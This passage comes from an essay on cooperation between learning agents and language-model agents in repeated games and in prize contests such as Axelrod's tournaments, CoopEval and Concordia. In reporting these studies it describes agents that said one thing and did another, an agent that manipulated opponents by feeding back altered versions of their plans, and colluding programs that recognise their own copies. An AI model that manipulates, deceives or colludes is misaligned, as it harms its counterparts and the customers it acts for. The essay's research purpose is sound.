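| GLM-5.1 | 8% | 21% | 72 | 954 |

With the direct prompt, six of the eight models wrote cooperative strategies that lost by 5 points or less per 1,000-round match, as TFT or grim trigger would. With the story, only GPT-5.4 Mini did. The other models' cooperative strategies lost by hundreds of points per match, so opponents must have exploited many of them repeatedly. For all eight models, aggressive players also took over more often with the story than with the direct prompt.

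The objection is partly right, because models seem to write quick, reliable retaliation mainly when they recognise the game. But the story prompt also requires the model to translate its negotiating strategy back into moves, and some of the retaliation may have been lost in that extra step. Cooperation didn't depend on recognising the game, since aggressive players still took over less often than they would have by chance.

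TFT benefits from facing an opponent trained on text about it. After six rounds of cooperation in a match with a 25 percent chance of ending each round, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that its opponent might be playing TFT and, if so, would retaliate against a defection, so it kept cooperating. The opponent was actually playing win-stay, lose-shift. Axelrod listed this kind of recognition among the reasons for TFT's success. Unlike a Q-learner, a language model can be deterred by retaliation it has never experienced.

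### Repetition compared with other remedies

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared how well repetition and other arrangements sustain cooperation between language models. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model and two settings of Gemini 3 Flash in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. The prompts told each model to maximise its own points. When the models played the game only once, all except GPT-4o defected nearly every time.

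They then added one of several mechanisms. With repetition, the same players had an 80 percent chance of meeting again after each round and saw the last three rounds. With reputation, partners changed every round, but players saw their new partner's record. A mediator played for anyone who chose to delegate, following a rule that everyone knew in advance. A contract set payments between players based on their moves. The models themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts.

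The table gives average payoffs over the four games, scaled so that universal defection earns 0 and universal cooperation earns 1. For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues let the better-scoring models spread through a simulated population.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation (partner's own record) | 0.32 | – |
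| Reputation (also the record of earlier partners) | 0.23 | – |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Repetition, which needs no outside authority, did almost as well as enforceable contracts once selection had removed the weaker players. Repetition works much less well when partners change. In the reputation setting, the models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet, the reverse of what a reciprocator would do. TFT depends on meeting the same opponent again, and these models did not find a workable way to judge strangers instead.

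The models cooperated most in the prisoner's dilemma. Tewolde and colleagues suspect this is because the game is simple or appears so often in training data. In the other games, some of the models often defected in the first round even when the game was repeated, so their willingness to open with cooperation may not extend far beyond the prisoner's dilemma.

### What the matches can show about deployed agents

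Companies have begun to use language models as agents that negotiate and buy things for people, and several of these studies present their results as a guide to how such agents will behave. The most useful finding for that purpose is that models differ a lot under identical instructions. A company that replaces one model with another may get an agent that no longer reciprocates. Tests of general ability wouldn't reveal this change, but a repeated game is an inexpensive way to check for it.

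A model's score in such a game can change with the setup and the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 defected nearly every time in Tewolde and colleagues' one-shot games but cooperated in about 70 percent of Affonso's ten-round ones. A single sentence about mistakes was enough to stop GPT-4 from continuing to defect in response to an earlier defection. A deployed agent works from long instructions that describe a business, a customer and a goal, any of which could also change how often it cooperates. Affonso planned to vary the cover story, the stated goal and the model's assigned personality, but didn't run those tests at scale.

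The matches in which models chose each move were also short, typically ten rounds or fewer, with only two possible moves and payoffs that both sides knew. By contrast, a supplier and a customer may deal with each other for years and disagree about whether a late delivery was a defection. The Concordia contest, in which language models faced social dilemmas described in ordinary language, comes closer to such real dealings.

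These experiments also do not show what happens when agents carry experience from one match to the next, because every model started each match with no memory of the last. An agent that keeps notes on its past matches, or that a developer retrains on their outcomes, would be learning in a fuller sense and could discover over many matches which opponents it can exploit.

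## Prize contests as a way to find failures of cooperation

In most comparisons of learning algorithms, the researchers choose the entrants, so they can find failures only in algorithms they already had in mind. An open contest could widen the search by inviting learning algorithms instead of fixed strategies and paying prizes for high scores. Its organisers would study the matches in which cooperation broke down as closely as the winning entry. Axelrod's first tournament exposed the kind of failure such a contest might find. Leslie Downing presumably didn't mean DOWNING to lock itself into defection against its own copy, but Axelrod revealed the flaw by running that match and publishing the score.

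### Where the proposal comes from

The proposal doesn't seem to have a single origin. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) gives a reason to expect unforeseen failures. It argues that failures among interacting learning systems are likely to be surprising, but that designers can avoid or reduce them if they anticipate them. One of its examples is a pair of simple pricing programs that raised the price of an ordinary biology book on Amazon to tens of millions of dollars. For illustration, if one seller's program always charges 1 percent less than its rival and the rival's charges 25 percent more, each pair of updates raises both prices by about 24 percent, and after 50 pairs a $50 book costs about $2 million. The failure appears only when the two rules interact, and either could work well on its own.

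*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) calls for tasks in which cooperation is learnable, measurable and crucial to success. It argues that machine learning has paid too much attention to games like chess and Go, where one player's gain is the other's loss. About 10 to 15 percent of multi-agent citations in machine-learning papers went to work on such games, compared with 2 percent in economics papers.

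Also in 2020, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, asked whether ordinary adversarial training would find cooperation failures. In adversarial training, developers search for situations where a system fails, then retrain it on them. The organisation suggested that this might miss a tendency to make destructive threats. A system whose threats usually work gets a high score, so a search for low scores could easily overlook them. The opponents in such a search also tend to come from the same developer as the system. Stastny and colleagues found that agents trained separately can fail to cooperate because they follow different standards of fairness. A contest would supply opponents that other people built on different assumptions.

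The prizes and the unfamiliar opponents come from contests that the Cooperative AI Foundation has helped to organise since 2023. Another open contest, *The open strategy dictator game*, examines whether letting players read each other's strategies stabilises cooperation or exposes it to new ways of failing. But none of the contests described below tested the full proposal, because people entered fixed programs, agents they had already trained or instructions for a language model, and no contest required an algorithm that would keep learning from one match to the next.

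### Collusion in the 2004 tournament

In the 2004 rerun of Axelrod's tournament, a Southampton University team entered 60 of the 223 programs. The team's programs opened with a set series of moves by which they could recognise one another. Most of them then cooperated while a favoured program defected, so it got T in round after round and they got S.

With Axelrod's payoffs, a program with 59 such helpers gets about 5 points a round from each of them. It then needs to average only 2.28 against its other 163 opponents to match a program that gets 3 from everybody. If the helpers also defect against all outsiders, an outsider that reciprocates can average at most about 2.46, and the favoured program can match that by averaging 1.54 against the other 163.

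The Southampton programs cooperated extremely well with one another, to the detriment of all other entrants. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) treats this kind of cooperation as a separate kind of failure. It distinguishes settings where people want AI agents to cooperate from settings where people want them to compete, such as markets, and classes cooperation in competitive settings as collusion. A contest that counted only defections would not detect collusion.

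A limit of one entry per team would have stopped the Southampton team, but it wouldn't keep a learner from developing a signal to recognize its own copies, as two machines in the 2018 population experiments did without anyone programming it. *Learning multiagent coordination in the absence of communication channels* (2018) aimed to discover such signals through reinforcement learning.

### The LessWrong contests

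In 2011, readers of the online forum LessWrong entered a contest with matches of exactly 100 rounds. The winner among the 21 different strategies was a variant of tit-for-tat that gave up on uncooperative opponents and defected in the last two rounds. None of the six strategies that were never the first to defect reached the top five.

The organiser later added strategies from a second group of people and simulated a thousand generations. By generation 600, only three strategies remained. Two of them began defecting in round 99 and the third in round 98, so the third beat either of the others by 397 points to 390. It was then the rarest of the three, but by the end it made up more than two thirds of the population. Defecting one round earlier gave it an advantage, as the backward induction argument predicts.

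One entry in the 2011 contest was a learner that modelled its opponent as a random process, much as DOWNING did, and updated its estimates after every round. It scored less than a player that chose its moves at random. The organiser thought the learner had lost more points by experimenting than it could gain from what it learned, which is plausible in a match of only 100 rounds.

A second contest, held in 2013 with a prize of 0.5 bitcoin, let each program read its opponent's source code before making a single move. Programs could therefore try to predict the opponent's move from its code instead of learning from past rounds. Some of the 21 entries were intricate, but the top three all ignored the opponent's code and moved at random, with the winner favouring defection. This may have worked because a program that runs a random player's code to test it can see one move in the test and face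 a different one in the game.

One entrant announced in advance a program that would cooperate only with players willing to cooperate with an unconditional cooperator, but instead submitted one that defected against exactly those players. Anyone who had designed an entry around the announcement would have lost points as a result, and no one could tell why from the match records alone.

### Melting Pot and Concordia

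More recent contests use richer games and opponents the entrants haven't seen. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Melting Pot Contest 2023*, run with Google DeepMind and MIT, offered $10,000 in prizes for agents trained by reinforcement learning. Entrants submitted a group of agents for each of four games with up to 16 players. The organisers placed these agents among unfamiliar ones, sometimes as the majority and sometimes as the minority. Agents in the majority had to keep cooperation going despite a few strangers, while those in the minority had to fit in with whatever the others already did.

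The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest 2024* applied the same idea to language models, again with $10,000 in prizes. Its agents haggled over fruit, planned a strike, negotiated an alliance between villages, chose a pub with friends and played games such as the prisoner's dilemma on a reality show. Another language model, acting as game master, determined the result of each action. All entrants had to use the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and competed by writing the code and instructions around it.

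*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 197 people took part and 25 teams submitted final agents. After a development phase with public scenarios, the agents faced 14 new ones. The top five then played each other and a baseline agent supplied by the organisers. The table gives their ranks, with Elo ratings in brackets.

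| Agent | New scenarios | Final |
|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | 1 (1588) | 6 (1433) |
| Fluffyagent | 2 (1577) | 2 (1538) |
| Super_agent | 3 (1566) | 4 (1476) |
| Cgcal | 4 (1564) | 1 (1561) |
| Loss aversion agent | 5 (1562) | 3 (1533) |
| Baseline | 16 (1477) | 5 (1459) |

MegaMind, which led before the final, finished below the baseline. It had several personalities and picked one to counter each opponent, whereas the winner, Cgcal, looked for common ground with the other agents while taking its own profit into account. These results are weak evidence that countering works only against weak opponents, because MegaMind's first-stage lead was just 24 Elo points. On the usual scale, a lead of that size means the higher-rated agent comes out ahead about 53 percent of the time. Three other ranking methods also put Cgcal first in the final and MegaMind fourth.

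The average score in the new scenarios was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five agents did significantly better than the baseline. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Smith and colleagues found that agents often got distracted from their task or made selfish decisions, and attributed many of these problems to the underlying model. Entrants also complained that their agents said one thing and then did another.

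These are mostly failures of competence, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* distinguishes from the failures of agents that pursue their goals well. Gemma 2 was a small model even in 2024, so a stronger model might avoid many of these failures and have quite different problems.

Some entrants prepared for conflict in a contest meant to reward cooperation. One agent tried to detect copies of itself to cooperate with them, and another tried to identify colluders. A third repeated altered versions of its opponents' stated plans back to them to manipulate their reasoning. The third agent's creators described the contest as zero-sum, although the organisers had chosen scenarios where everyone could gain.

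### What prizes by rank reward

Part of the conflict in such contests may come from the prizes. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld argues that the most principled approach would be to pay entrants in proportion to their points. But that would pay people just for entering, and charging an entry fee might bring the contest under gambling law. Prestige also tends to go to the top few whatever the organisers do. Contests therefore usually reward rank, which creates two bad incentives.

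The better-known incentive is to take risks. A cautious strategy might reliably score 90 points and finish between tenth and twentieth. A risky one might have a 10 percent chance of scoring 100 and winning, and otherwise score 0. The risky strategy averages only 10 points, but it is the better entry if only first place earns a prize.

The other way to rise in rank is to harm rivals. Suppose Ann has 5,000 points and Bob has 5,050, and Ann can give up 1 point to make Bob lose 100 without his noticing. She has no reason to do this if she cares only about points, but if she cares about rank, she does it and passes him, 4,999 to 4,950.

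Oesterheld guesses that this matters little in simple prisoner's dilemma contests, because players have no way to hurt each other without losing much themselves. But the 2013 LessWrong contest had one. A program that crashed or ran out of time got the payoff for cooperating, while its opponent got the payoff it would have had against a defector. A defector that made another defector crash would still get P, but the other's payoff would fall from P to S. A reader pointed this out in the discussion of the rules, and the organiser replied that the advantage would be small with many entrants.

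That reply is right when all entrants have similar chances, since a random opponent is then unlikely to be the main rival for the prize. It is wrong if only two entrants have a realistic chance of winning. As Oesterheld points out, a match between those two becomes zero-sum if they can recognise each other, however many others take part. TFT would do badly in such a match for the same reason that it comes last when entrants are ranked by matches won.

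### Splitting the field

Oesterheld's remedy is to divide the entrants at random into two groups. Each entrant plays everyone in the other group and nobody in their own, and the organisers publish a separate ranking for each group. If Ann and Bob are in different groups, they don't compete for rank, so Ann gains nothing by giving up a point to lower Bob's score.

With 40 entrants split evenly into two groups, each entrant plays the 20 in the other group (not 19, as Oesterheld says) instead of all 39 others, and the number of matches falls from 780 to 400. Each score becomes a less reliable estimate of how well a strategy would do against such opponents in general. If scores vary independently from opponent to opponent, the random error grows by about 40 percent, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of opponents, and √(39/20) is about 1.4.

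If the organisers publish the programs, anyone can run the full round robin and announce an overall winner, so entrants who care about that title will again want to harm rivals. Publishing only the scores still lets people compare the two groups, especially in a large contest. Giving scores relative to the best in each group doesn't fully prevent this, because both groups may contain the same simple strategy, such as always-defect, and its two scores would reveal the difference between the scales. Publishing only the ranks would hide whether second place was close to first and might make risky strategies even more attractive.

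Secrecy is an awkward remedy in a contest meant to study failures, because researchers need the complete record. The organisers could share it with researchers privately, but outsiders would then have to trust the researchers' account of what went wrong.

The split also leaves some problems unsolved. The prize for first place still rewards risk-taking. Colluders can still help a favoured program if they are in the other group, and about half of a team's helpers would be. If entrants carry what they learn from match to match, they also still have an incentive to harm rivals. Ann could teach the learners in group B to defect against new opponents, including her rivals in group A. To prevent this, the organisers would have to give each pair fresh copies of both learners.

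### What the organisers must decide in advance

The most important choice is whether learning carries over between matches, because it determines what the contest tests. If every match starts afresh, a learner can adapt only within the match. If it keeps a separate memory of each opponent, two learners can adapt to each other over many matches. A learner with a single memory for all opponents is closest to a deployed system that keeps learning from experience, but its results depend on the order in which it meets them. After meeting always-defect, for example, it might never try cooperating with the next player. The organisers would need to repeat the contest in many random orders.

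Match length affects both the ranking and the temptation to defect at the end. As in Axelrod's second tournament, the organisers could use several match lengths without telling the players what they are, but over a much wider range, perhaps from 100 to 100,000 rounds. They could also publish a ranking for each length, since a single average would hide changes like generous TFT's fall in the ranking in Crandall and colleagues' longer matches.

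What entrants may observe also affects which failures can occur. A learner that sees only moves can mistake exploration for defection. One that can read its opponent's parameters can predict and steer its opponent's next update, and one that can run its opponent's code might make it crash. Entrants also need to know whether they will be told whom they are playing, because having that information determined whether Weis and colleagues' networks cooperated or defected.

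Some of the opponents should be secret. TFT, always-defect, an extortioner and a naive learner would all be useful choices because each has a known best reply. If two learners cooperate with TFT but defect against each other, both can learn the benefit of cooperating, so researchers can look for the cause of the defection in how the two learn together.

Prizes should depend on each entrant's own points. A reward for the pair's total would remove the dilemma, as it did for Kant-Q, and most of the failures the contest is supposed to find. The organisers can still record the total separately. In the IPD with Axelrod's payoffs, a pair that averages 1.2 points each per round loses 1.8 points per player compared with steady cooperation. The organisers could agree beforehand to investigate every pair that loses more than 1 point per player per round. Games in which fair-minded players disagree about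 the best outcome have no such obvious standard.

A useful record would contain every move, the random seeds, the code, and copies of each learner's parameters saved at regular intervals. Researchers could then restart a match shortly before cooperation broke down and change one thing at a time, much as Lee and colleagues did when they replayed DUOS's matches against the naive learner. Concordia's rules required all finalists to share their source code with the organisers and allowed the organisers to withhold prizes from anyone who didn't release it publicly.

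Finally, a contest needs a limit on computing power, or the team with the largest budget may win. Concordia capped the number of calls to the language model, but entrants still needed their own computing power for testing. Of the 20 teams that answered a survey afterwards, 14 said limited resources had held them back.

### Objections

Many of the failures that worry researchers can't happen in a game with two moves and known payoffs. *Agent properties for safe interactions* (2025) argues that another round of prisoner's dilemma is unlikely to help. *Multi-agent overoptimization and embedded agent world models* points to one reason. Several kinds of failure, including accidental steering and failed coordination, arise because agents don't fully know each other's objectives, but contest rules normally announce everyone's payoffs. A player in the iterated prisoner's dilemma also can't feed false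 data to its opponent or tamper with the computer it runs on.

This is a good argument against holding only prisoner's dilemma contests, but simple games make failures much easier to explain. Anyone can trace the match between two DOWNINGs by hand, while Smith and colleagues used a language model to summarise what their agents had done and judge whether it matched the code. Organisers could sensibly start with a matrix game, find out why cooperation broke down, and then check whether the same happens in a richer setting. They could also hide the payoffs or vary them between matches without giving up the simple format.

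Entrants will also fit their learners to the contest. Several Concordia teams reported much higher scores in the development phase than on the new scenarios, possibly because they had tuned their agents to the public ones. Teams watched the leaderboard, guessed the leaders' methods from their agents' names and adjusted their own, and a few chose obscure names to prevent this. Testing against hidden opponents reveals such overfitting but does not prevent it. The overfitting is partly useful for finding failures, because developers also tune commercial systems to the tests they know about, and cooperating only with familiar opponents is a failure worth finding.

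The results will depend on who enters, as they did for Axelrod. This is a serious problem for the ranking but matters less for finding failures. If two learners reliably fall into mutual defection and other researchers can reproduce it, the failure is real whoever else took part. However, the contest can't show how common such failures are elsewhere, and finding none would be weak evidence of safety. Entrants may also build quite different learners from those that companies deploy.

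The most troubling objection is that a prize for points also rewards exploiting others. Dafoe and colleagues warn that some of the abilities that help agents cooperate are closely related to those that help them coerce others. A contest could produce strategies that are better at extortion, and the organizers could then publish the code.

Defenders of contests can reply that exploiters are needed to test whether a cooperative learner is robust. Lee and colleagues trained exploiters and used them to improve DUOS. Exploiters built by outsiders would be a harder test, because outsiders don't share the blind spots of the people who built the target. This reply is convincing for small matrix games, where a winning exploiter is of little use except against other contest entries. It is weaker for contests between language-model agents, because a way to manipulate one agent in a haggling game might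 also work on an agent that spends a customer's money. Organisers of such contests could tell the developers of the affected models first and publish the method later, as security researchers often do with software flaws.
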